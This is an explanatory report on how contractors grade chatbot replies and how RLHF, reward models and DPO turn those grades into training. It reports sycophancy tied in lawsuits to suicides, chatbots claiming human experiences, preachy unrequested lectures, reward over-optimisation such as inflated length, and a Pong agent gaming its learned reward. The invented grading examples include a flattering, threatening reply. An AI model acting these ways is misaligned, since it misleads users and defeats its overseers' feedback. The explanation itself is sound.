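# How human contractors review user chats to grade and improve chatbots

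## What is human review of chatbot conversations?

A company that runs a chatbot may pay people to read users' conversations and score the chatbot's replies. These reviewers are often contractors working through an outside firm, and their scores help shape how later versions of the chatbot answer. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has hundreds of contractors doing this work. Few users seem to expect it. Someone who handles the conversations told Cox that ChatGPT's users probably have no idea. That is one worker's guess, but some users asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it private, which also suggests they didn't expect a person to read it.

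### From a language model to a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, which is a program that predicts text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the idea with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." During training the model has to fill gaps like this one across millions of sentences. Its early guesses are largely random. The training procedure keeps making small adjustments to the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determine what it produces, and the guesses move towards words that fit, such as "right" or "around". (Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.)

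"Right", "around" and "back" would all complete the sentence, so the model chooses among them partly by chance, and the same question can get different answers. Grading depends on this variation. A company can run one question through the model several times and ask a person which answer is best.

A program that predicts text well is not necessarily helpful. A model trained only to predict text might respond to a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes two broad training steps in its public notice. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text and becomes something like a sophisticated autocomplete. Post-training turns it into a system that follows instructions, gives useful answers and avoids harmful ones. During post-training, the model generates several answers to one question,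 and people evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers also give the model examples of good answers to imitate.

A prompt is what the user writes, and a response is what the chatbot writes back. A grader is a person paid to read a conversation and score the responses in it. Companies also call graders raters, reviewers, evaluators or AI trainers. Graders follow a grading guide, a set of written instructions on what counts as a good response. One guide for the ChatGPT work, which Cox quotes, calls for responses that grasp what the user wants, give accurate help, and read as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two sensible people could disagree about how warm is appropriate, and much of grading involves similar judgments, so companies also pay checkers to review other graders' work.

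The best-known way to train a chatbot on such judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Graders compare two or more responses to the same prompt and say which is better. Engineers use many of these verdicts to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would score a response that nobody has yet read. The chatbot then produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Each verdict comes too late to help the person whose conversation is being graded, but it has a very small effect on the answers other people will get from a later version. Companies can also use grades more directly, to test whether a new version is better than the old one.

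### Why people read chats

Improving the model is only one reason for a person to read a user's conversation. OpenAI says in its help page on consumer data that its staff and service providers may access conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or troubleshoot the product, handle legal matters, and improve model performance. Apart from legal matters, these are three ordinary kinds of review, with little in common except that a person reads a user's chat.

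This report covers grading for quality, in which reviewers read chats to improve the model. They judge the response, including whether it was accurate, answered the question, or flattered the user. Reviewers who check for abuse or danger mostly judge the user, who may be breaking the company's rules or planning to hurt someone else. Support workers and engineers who are investigating a fault want to know why the product misbehaved, and may not care about the quality of the prose.

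In practice, grading and safety review overlap somewhat. Cox treats the ChatGPT grading work as distinct from OpenAI's publicly announced safety reviews, in which people look at chats from users who seem to be planning violence. Yet the graders' instructions require them to pass on any conversation that raises a possible safety concern. Google, which makes the chatbot Gemini, describes both activities under one heading in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Reviewers assess responses in order to improve them, and chats are also reviewed to keep the service secure and deal with violations of its terms.

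The distinction matters most when a user changes their privacy settings, because opting out of grading does not make a chat private. OpenAI's opt-out covers only model improvement, so the other grounds for access still apply. Google says explicitly that turning off its Keep Activity setting stops future chats from going to reviewers to improve its services, but that human reviewers may still help protect "Google, our users, and the public".

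### Real chats and chats written for the purpose

Contractors grade users' conversations, but they also write prompts themselves, playing the part of a user, and grade the chatbot's replies. OpenAI mentions both sources, listing users, human trainers and researchers among those who provide or generate material for its models.

Paid workers can produce a very large volume of conversation this way. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Between May 2025 and April 2026, roughly 50,000 people had access to the company's human-feedback platforms through the channel the report describes, and they generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model as well as rate fixed sets of answers. The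 total includes some traffic from Anthropic's own teams and some from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful responses, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale of grading. Google gives no comparable figure for real user chats, saying only that reviewers read "a subset".

Prompts written by contractors expose no user's secrets, and the company can order exactly what it needs, such as five hundred questions about tax in Portuguese. But a contractor who invents a question about divorce may not write it the way someone going through one would. Real users leave out half the background, change the subject, paste in a document without explaining it, and come back an hour later in a different mood. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles this has reason to look at real conversations, and that choice raises the privacy questions around human review. Doubts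 about the quality of the grades apply to both invented prompts and real conversations.

Whether a company trains on users' conversations by default depends on the company and the type of account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, but excludes business accounts unless the customer opts in. If someone who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a response, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. A conversation can be used for training without any human grader having seen it.

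### Before chatbots

Technology companies paid people to judge the output of their software well before chatbots became popular. Search engines are the oldest relevant example. According to Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, Google has thousands of quality raters who help test and improve its search results, and now its AI results. Schwartz, who edits a trade site about search, saw OpenAI's contractors as the same arrangement under another name.

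The practice came to public notice in 2019 through news reports about voice assistants. That April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of workers around the world listening to users' requests to its assistant, Alexa, and that Apple and Google had people doing similar work for their assistants. In August, Frier (2019) reported in *Facebook Stops Recording Users’ Audio, as Contract Transcriptionists Express Ethical Concerns* that Facebook had been paying hundreds of outside contractors to transcribe clips of its users' audio. Nobody told the contractors where the clips came from or why Facebook wanted them transcribed. Employees at TaskUs, one of the firms involved, could not publicly name their client and referred to it by the code name "Prism".

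Facebook confirmed the practice and said it had paused it more than a week earlier. It said that the contractors were checking whether its software had understood the messages correctly, that the clips were anonymous, and that the users had chosen to have their voice chats in the Messenger app transcribed. The users had agreed to transcription, but Frier read the company's data policy and found that it did not tell them a person might listen. The policy described "systems" that process content automatically, and vendors that help to analyse how people use the products. Some of the contractors thought the work was unethical because users had not been told that people might hear their messages.

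The other companies also cut back human review, at least for a time. Apple and Google said they had stopped, and Amazon said it would let users opt out. Microsoft had a similar episode, in which contractors often heard children's voices because Xbox consoles had started recording by accident, according to Smith (2025) in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Human review of voice did not end, though. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says in the privacy notice for its Quest headsets' AI assistant that trained personnel help review stored recordings and transcripts, and that it alters the pitch of the voices first.

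The move from voice clips to chatbots changed the job. The Facebook contractors checked a machine's transcript against a recording, and most clips had a right answer because the user either said "call Anna" or did not. A grader who reads a chatbot's advice to someone in a failing marriage has nothing comparable to check it against. The 2019 contractors heard clips, while a chatbot grader may read a whole conversation, sometimes one in which the user has treated the chatbot as a friend or a therapist.

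When Meta launched its own chatbot features in September 2023, it said in the announcement *Privacy Matters* (Clark, 2023) that it uses both automated technology and people to review interactions with its AI. The review is meant partly to keep personal information out of responses and partly to improve the model's performance. This disclosure drew much less attention than the accounts that workers later gave to reporters.

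### Who does it now

Four of the largest chatbot companies are known to use human review to improve their models:

- OpenAI has contractors rate ChatGPT's responses to real prompts under the code name Project Lily, as Cox reported, and its help pages allow service providers to see chats for model improvement unless the user has opted out.
- Meta uses contractors from the platforms Outlier and Alignerr to review real conversations with Meta AI, according to workers whose accounts Smith relays, and the company confirms that it works with contractors to improve its training data.
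- Google has reviewers, some of them from outside firms, judge whether Gemini's responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.
- Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who switch the relevant setting on, and says it removes account identifiers first, as Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes.

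It is hard to establish how many people do this work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal document that gives the number of contractors on OpenAI's projects as more than ten thousand. That figure covers a range of projects and includes checkers, so it should not be taken as the number who read users' chats. Project Lily itself reportedly had hundreds. Even a few hundred graders can review many conversations. In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025), one Meta contractor reported reviewing thousands of chats a week.

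## What does a grader do with a conversation?

The most detailed public description of a grading task is of OpenAI's Project Lily. Cox saw the instruction guides, the rating system, the workers' Slack channels and several real prompts, and reported the order of the work. Some details, including how many responses a grader compares, are less certain because they come only from secondary accounts of Cox's story.

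### The steps of a Project Lily task

A grader opens a dashboard and picks one of the available tasks. The screen then shows a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. A summary of what the user has previously used ChatGPT for may appear above the prompt. Before graders see the text, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal details. Graders who still find any must escalate the task.

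The grader reads the prompt and then writes a summary of what they think the user is asking for. People often make requests that can be read in more than one way. Someone who pastes in a cover letter and types "thoughts?" may want the typos fixed, or may want an honest opinion on whether to apply at all. A grader who assumes the user wants typos fixed will be annoyed by a response that questions the application. Cox doesn't say why graders write the summary, but doing so commits them to a reading before they score anything. The summary also lets someone who disagrees with a score see whether the disagreement is about the response or about what the user wanted.

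Finally, the grader rates and critiques a set of responses that ChatGPT generated for the prompt. This general procedure is well supported because Cox saw the rating system. According to one secondary account, there are four responses, and the grader marks at least three passages that fit or break the guide, scores each response from 1 to 7, and explains the scores. The 1-to-7 scale also appears in Le Fil IA's *OpenAI emploie des centaines de prestataires qui lisent vos conversations avec ChatGPT* (2026), but this is weak confirmation because AI agents wrote that article from another outlet's story and no person read it before publication. The figures of four responses and three passages come only from the secondary account.

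The marked passages and written reasons show why a response got its score. A response might get a 4 because it rambles, or because it is crisp and useful apart from one terrible sentence, and an engineer who saw only the 4 would not know which fault to fix.

OpenAI's contractors may not use AI in their work, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, and some have lost their jobs over this rule. For checkers, the ban covers even AI translation and Grammarly, a program that corrects writing.

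### What the guide rewards and penalises

The guide's standard of accurate and "appropriately warm" help is too general to use for scoring. The more specific criteria come mostly from secondary accounts. Cox refers to several guides, so these criteria may come from different documents or versions.

Accuracy is the least clear of them. The guide calls for accurate help, but Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) says that the project does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and suggests that separate teams handle the rest. Both can be true if OpenAI expects graders to notice errors but not to search for them. On that reading, a response that named Sydney as the capital of Australia would lose marks, but one that gave the wrong deadline for an Ohio tax form probably wouldn't, unless the grader already knew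 the correct date.

A response is useful if it does what the user asked for, so the grader judges usefulness against the summary they have already written. Length matters too, according to the account that gives the number of responses, but the right length depends on the prompt. Four paragraphs may be too short for a comparison of two mortgages and too long for an answer about how long to boil an egg.

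The style criteria cover smaller irritations. Tech Times UK lists condescending language, emojis and excessive "AI-speak", which presumably means stock phrases typical of chatbots. Graders can easily spot an emoji, but whether language is condescending depends a good deal on the reader. An explanation from first principles might insult an accountant but help a nineteen-year-old who needs it to fill in a first tax return.

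Graders also look for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cox notes that, according to several lawsuits, the sycophancy of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-4o, contributed to several people's suicides. Agreement alone isn't sycophantic, since users are often right, so the grader has to judge whether the user's plan or essay is good before deciding whether the chatbot's praise was earned.

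A related fault is copying the user's intensity. If someone writes in a panic, a panicky response can make things worse, even if it is accurate. This criterion conflicts with the demand for warmth, because people often show sympathy by taking on some of the other person's mood. A flat, administrative tone would avoid copying the user but fail on warmth.

The rules on human experience are more definite. The chatbot may say "I found some information", Tech Times UK reports, but it may not open a recipe with "as a chef, I like to..." or tell an unhappy user "I know what that's like". The first phrase is acceptable because it describes something the system did, whereas the others imply a career or a past that it doesn't have. Many ordinary phrases are harder to classify. "I'm sorry to hear that" could be a claim to feel sorrow or just politeness, and "I'd be happy to help" is ambiguous in the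 same way. A grader who penalised every such phrase would push the chatbot towards sounding mechanical.

One grader called the work "very rote" but also said that the rules constantly change and often clash. These complaints are hard to reconcile, since rote work needs stable rules. Perhaps the routine of reading, summarising, marking and scoring is rote, but the judgements it requires are not.

### "Preachy" responses at Google and Meta

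Business Insider reported in 2025 that graders on projects for Google and Meta, run through the contributor platforms Outlier and Alignerr, were told to watch for a different fault, "preachy" responses. In the ordinary sense of the word, a preachy response lectures or judges a user who only asked for help. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest flight to Lisbon and get a paragraph on carbon emissions before any prices.

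The closest match in Project Lily is the rule against condescending language. The emphasis on sycophancy addresses the opposite problem, in which the chatbot treats the user as right instead of as someone who needs correcting. Penalizing preachiness too heavily could produce more sycophancy, and vice versa. If graders mark down every unrequested caution, a later version of the chatbot may learn not to warn a user who is about to make a serious mistake. Marking down every agreeable response may teach it to find fault with everything.

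Under both sets of instructions, the grader has to decide when unrequested advice is worth giving. A warning is easy to defend when someone asks how many sleeping pills are safe to take with wine, but hard to defend when they ask for a good wine to go with lamb. Many real prompts are less clear. For example, someone might ask for help with a resignation letter and mention in passing that they have no other job lined up. One sentence about money might be kind here, but three paragraphs would be preachy. A guide can include examples of each, but it can't define in advance exactly when a sensible remark becomes preachy.

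### An invented example

Cox read several real prompts but quoted none, to protect sources. The prompt, responses and scores below are invented but use the format and criteria described above.

A user writes: "landlord is keeping my ENTIRE deposit because of a few scuff marks on the wall. I'm FURIOUS. write me a text to send him". The grader summarises the request as "The user wants a short message, ready to send, that will help get the deposit back." The chatbot has produced four responses.

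**Response A** reads: "Here's a text you could send: 'Hi, I don't agree that a few scuff marks justify keeping my whole deposit. Please send me an itemised list of the deductions and return the rest by Friday.' If he refuses, tell me where you live and I'll look up how to dispute it."

**Response B** begins "Here are three versions, depending on how firm you want to be" and gives a polite text, a firm one and a very firm one. It then gives two paragraphs of advice about taking photographs and keeping records, which include the sentence "By law, he has 14 days to return your deposit."

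**Response C** reads: "I know what that's like. I once lost a deposit the same way. Try this: 'Hi, a few scuff marks are normal wear and tear. Please return my full deposit by Friday.'"

**Response D** reads: "That is OUTRAGEOUS!!! You're completely right and he's a thief. Send him this: 'You're a thief and you know it. Give me back every penny TODAY or you'll be sorry.'" An angry-face emoji follows.

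| Response | Marked passage | Score | Grader's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "send me an itemised list of the deductions" (fits) | 6 | Short, calm and ready to send. "Return the rest" concedes part of the money before the landlord has justified keeping any. |
| B | "Here are three versions" (breaks) | 5 | The firm text is good, but the user has to choose between three and read advice they didn't ask for. |
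| C | "I once lost a deposit the same way" (breaks) | 3 | Good text. The opening claims an experience that a chatbot can't have had. |
| D | "You're completely right and he's a thief" (breaks) | 2 | Copies the user's anger, flatters them, and supplies a threat that could be used against them. |

Graders can settle some of this with the guide. The emoji in D counts against it, as do the capitals and exclamation marks that match the user's fury. Calling the landlord a thief is sycophantic, because the chatbot has heard only one side of the story and doesn't know how bad the marks are. The opening of C breaks the rule about human experience almost word for word.

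The rule doesn't specify how much that opening should lower the score. C arguably contains the best text of the four, since it asks for the whole deposit and gives a reason. Without its first two sentences, it might have beaten A. This grader treated the false claim as serious and gave C a 3. Another grader could reasonably give it a 5, reasoning that the user will copy the text, forget the preamble and be well served. Both would agree on which passage breaks the guide and could cite it in their reasons.

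The choice between A and B depends mostly on length. The user might appreciate three versions if they have never argued with a landlord, but the grader has to guess whether they have. The user asked for "a text", which slightly favours A.

D's low score depends partly on how the grader summarized the request. If the grader had written "The user is furious and wants a message that says so," D would seem to have done what the user wanted, though clumsily. It would still lose marks for the threat and the emoji, but a 4 would be easier to defend. The prompt is consistent with this summary, and the user wrote FURIOUS in capitals.

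The grader did not mark B's sentence about the law, which may matter more to the user than anything else in the four responses. The deadline for returning a deposit varies by place, and the user didn't say where they live. Fourteen days isn't obviously wrong, so a grader who flags only obvious mistakes has no reason to check it. If the real deadline is thirty days, a response that scored 5 may lead the user to confidently tell the landlord something false.

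None of the four responses is preachy. If A had ended with "Before you send this, ask yourself whether the damage might be worse than you think," a grader on one of the Google or Meta projects might have marked it down for lecturing. The advice is decent, though, because a tenant who has misjudged the damage could lose the dispute.

### Other kinds of task

Microsoft's graders get very different advice on how to decide. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes a project in which contractors see two edits of a picture side by side and choose the better one. The pictures were uploaded by users of Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. The instructions tell contractors to trust their intuition and, when in doubt, to "go with your first impression". The stated reason is that people notice small differences in quality that they find hard to put into words.

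Relying on first impressions makes sense for pictures, because a shadow that falls the wrong way looks odd before anyone can say why. First impressions are probably a worse guide to text, where flattery and confident mistakes can both seem good at first. The fourteen-day deadline in the invented example looks fine at a glance. Project Lily's graders have to point to particular words and give reasons, which is slower but lets a checker dispute their reasoning.

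The Copilot work also shows how narrow a judgement of quality can be. Many of the requests are sexual, and some involve pictures of real women. The contractors judge whether the edit did what the user asked, not whether Copilot should have made the image. One complained on an internal message board of having to focus on "what model generated the appropriate bust size".

Google's reviewers may rewrite a response, which usually takes more time and effort than scoring it. Response C above would take a few seconds to fix, because the grader would only need to delete the first two sentences, but response D would need a new text and a new opening. A rewrite gives developers an example for the model to imitate, while a score of 2 shows only that the response was bad.

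In a multi-turn task, the grader judges a conversation with several exchanges, or holds one with the chatbot and rates it along the way. This reveals faults that a single response can't show. A chatbot may suggest chicken to a user who said six messages earlier that they were vegetarian. It may also give the right answer, stand by it when the user first objects, and abandon it at the third objection. A grader who saw only the last response might find it polite and not realize that the chatbot's original answer was right.

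In a fact check, by contrast, the grader goes through one response in detail, breaking it into separate claims and looking each one up. To check the sentence about the deposit, a grader would need to know where the user lives and then find the rule that applies there. This could easily take longer than scoring all four responses for tone, which may be one reason to give the work to a separate team. It also requires different skills, since someone who is good at noticing condescension may be bad at reading a housing statute.

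### What the documents leave unknown

The published accounts don't identify the model that Project Lily's graders were scoring. The four responses could have come from the public version of ChatGPT, an unreleased version, or several versions being compared. The Copilot contractor's complaint about "what model" did better suggests that Microsoft was comparing models, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI was doing. It is also unclear whether the four responses included the one the user originally received.

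The accounts also don't explain what happens to the scores. Cox says the contractors are training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human, while Tech Times UK calls the work evaluation. It could be both. If OpenAI uses the scores to test a new version, the average over many prompts matters, and a rise from 4.8 to 5.1 would be an improvement. If it turns them into preference comparisons, each recording which of two responses is better, the four scores in the invented example yield six comparisons: A beats B, C and D; B beats C and D; and C beats D. The two-point gap between B and C would then count the same as the one-point gap between A and B, unless OpenAI also kept the sizes of the gaps. If OpenAI wants to remove one particular habit, such as claiming to be a chef, the marked passages may be more useful than the scores.

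It would also help to know how many graders score each conversation, how OpenAI picks the conversations, and how heavily each criterion counts. A single grader's 3 for response C is one person's opinion about how bad a false claim is, and scores from ten graders would show whether people agree. Because the rules change, the same response might earn a 5 under one version of the guide and a 3 under the next.

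## How do grades change a chatbot?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic do not disclose how they currently use grades to change their chatbots. The best available guide is a method that OpenAI published in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al.) describes how the company built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using the judgements of about 40 contractors.

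They first train the language model to imitate example responses that the contractors wrote, then apply standard RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still calls RLHF the dominant technique for fitting a pre-trained model to human goals, though companies now vary almost every part of it.

### From scores to a reward model

The four invented responses to the angry tenant scored 6, 5, 3 and 2, which gives six preference comparisons. In general, K ranked responses give K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so one task produced 6 to 36 comparisons.

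The six comparisons are not independent opinions, because three of them depend on the same reading of response A. When OpenAI's engineers shuffled all the comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. The engineers solved this by keeping all the comparisons from each prompt together.

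The conversion discards the size of the gaps between scores, but those gaps can be unreliable because one grader's 5 may be another's 3. People also find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots on people's judgements, found that comparisons were much easier to give consistently than scores.

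The reward model starts as a copy of the language model. Engineers remove its last layer, which produces a probability for each possible next token, and put in one that produces a single number, the reward. To train it they need a formula that connects rewards with people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

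Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work in much the same way, because the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

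The loss measures how badly the reward model predicted a grader's choice:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The logarithm is the natural one. Suppose that partway through training the reward model gives rewards of 2 to response A, 1 to C, 0 to B and −1 to D. It scores C above B, although the grader ranked B above C.

| Grader's choice | Reward gap | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
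|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| A over C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A over D | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| B over C | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| B over D | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| C over D | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the grader chose the response with the higher reward and 1.31 if the grader chose the other one. The one comparison in which the grader chose the response with the lower reward accounts for more than half of the total loss. The average loss over the six comparisons is 0.37, and swapping the rewards of B and C would reduce it to 0.21.

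The model computes rewards from its parameters, so training can't swap B's and C's rewards directly. Instead, it adjusts the parameters to lower C's reward and raise B's. This also changes the rewards of similar responses, which is how judgments on a few thousand prompts affect answers to millions. For example, if C lost because it invented a memory of a lost deposit, a response that claims to remember a bad divorce may lose some reward too.

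Under this formula, the gap between two rewards depends on how many graders prefer one response, not on how strongly they prefer it. If 73 graders in 100 choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1. Suppose one response gives a wrong legal deadline, three graders in ten notice and choose the other response, and the rest split evenly. Then 65% prefer the correct response, and the best-fitting gap is about 0.6. If 95% of graders are mildly irritated by an emoji and choose the version without it, the gap is about 2.9. A reward model trained on those choices would penalize the emoji much more than the wrong deadline.

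InstructGPT's reward models predicted contractors' choices fairly well, but far from perfectly. In a test that split the contractors into five groups, the models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings had been used in training, and 69.6% of those made by contractors in the group left out. The small drop suggests that the models had learned preferences the contractors shared, not only individual tastes.

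### Training the chatbot against the reward model

Once the reward model works, reinforcement learning can begin. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the chatbot can change in one step. No grader reads the chatbot's responses at this stage. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

The training aims to make this quantity as large as possible:

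E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the first term, x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response, r(x, y) is the reward for that response, and E means the average over many prompts and responses. Training on this term alone would push the chatbot toward higher reward without regard to anything else.

The other term penalizes changes to the chatbot. π is the chatbot in training, treated as a set of probabilities for every possible response, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. To calculate it, engineers divide the probability of a chatbot's response under π by its probability under π_ref, take the logarithm, and average over many responses the chatbot produces. The result is zero if the chatbot hasn't changed. Engineers also choose the number β, which sets the penalty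 for each unit of change.

The ideal chatbot multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Earlier researchers derived this general result, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) restates it. If two responses start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 1, and β is 0.5, the response with the higher reward gains a factor of e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4, over the other, so its share rises from 50% to 88%.

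The chatbot stops at 88% because giving the better response more often would raise the penalty by more than the reward. If we count the worse response's reward as 0, always giving the better one would earn an average reward of 1, but the divergence would be 0.69 and the penalty half of that, which leaves 0.65. At 88%, the average reward is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.16, which leaves 0.72.

β affects how far the chatbot exaggerates its graders' preferences. A reward gap of 1 between two responses means that about 73% of graders would choose the higher-scoring one. In this example, the chatbot would also give that response about 73% of the time with β at 1, but 88% of the time with β at 0.5 and almost always with β at 0.1.

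The result also depends on how likely the better response was before training. If its probability started at only 1%, the same reward gap and β would raise it to about 7%. A chatbot that rarely asks where the tenant lives will still rarely ask after this amount of training, even if graders like the question. This is one reason to begin with examples written by people, which can make a rare kind of response common enough for reinforcement learning to work on.

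### Over-optimisation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the chatbot from settling on a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw during its own training. The reward model only roughly approximates the graders' judgement, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything they compared. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning will lead the chatbot to produce such text if the reward model happens to score it highly.

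Length is the usual example of a flaw in reward models. Longer answers are often better because they contain more, so a reward model may learn to score length itself highly. The chatbot then produces longer and longer answers, until they are much longer than people would prefer. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries that people had improved by making them shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

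Measuring the effect properly would require people to judge a huge number of responses at every stage of training. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained chatbots to score well on the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

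The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R = d(a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the data. While d is small, the chatbot improves as d increases. Past the peak, the subtracted term grows faster than the rest of the formula, and the chatbot gets worse. If the curve holds far enough out, a chatbot loses everything it had gained when d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

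Better reward models delayed the decline. Larger models could withstand more optimisation, as could those trained on more comparisons, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons brought no improvement, but using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. Researchers still lack a good rule for predicting how much improvement additional data will bring. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect.

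Their results complicate the case for the penalty, which in their experiments worked only like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, a chatbot trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as one trained without it. The researchers add that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings. The experiments support limiting how far the chatbot moves from the starting model. The penalty is one way to do that, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors.

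Stiennon and colleagues had already found the same rise and fall with real people, which helps answer the objection that this study used a model in their place. They trained several summarising models against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked contractors to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, and in the end the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the contractors' preferences.

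Another remedy is to collect new grades as the chatbot changes and its responses drift away from those the graders compared. Engineers can collect comparisons of the new responses, train a new reward model and start again. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds would add b · d · log k to the final gold score, assuming a and b stay the same across rounds. Each further round adds less, but a company still has a reason to keep employing graders after the first version of its chatbot works.

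### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power and is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both steps and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

The idea is to run the earlier solution backwards. If the ideal chatbot multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), then anyone who knows the chatbot's probabilities can work out the rewards it implies:

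r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The vertical bar means "given", so π(y|x) is the probability of the response given the prompt. The last term would be very hard to compute, because it involves every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the loss for DPO:

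loss = −log σ(β · log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

Here y_w is the response the grader preferred and y_l is the other response. The two methods give the same result in the two-response example. Both responses began with a probability of 50%, β was 0.5, and reinforcement learning moved them to 88% and 12%. Those numbers make the expression inside σ equal to 1, the original reward gap in the example.

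At each step, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. It makes a larger change when the chatbot's implied reward is higher for the rejected response. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

Researchers tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. DPO was also far simpler to run, which probably contributed more to its popularity than its slightly better results.

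A drawback of DPO is that it learns from a fixed collection of responses, which another model may have written, while reinforcement learning scores the chatbot's current responses. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from September 2026, preferred reinforcement learning for this reason. DPO also has no separate reward model to score responses to prompts that no grader has seen.

DPO does not avoid over-optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from Gao and colleagues also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, describes the same pattern. Its developers used DPO with between 150,000 and 260,000 preference pairs. Performance improved up to a point that depended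 on the task, then declined with more training.

### The experiments behind the method

Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, Christiano and colleagues used it to teach a program behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily define or demonstrate. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractors had one or two sentences of instructions and usually took three to five seconds to choose the better clip. Their choices trained a reward model while the program learned to earn higher scores from it.

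With 700 comparisons, the programs nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on all eight robotics tasks. On the seven Atari games, the results were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and in one game the program never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a mathematical definition of a backflip. They used 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour.

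The same study showed why people have to keep giving feedback during training. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, because the reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. The program then kept up the same rally indefinitely.

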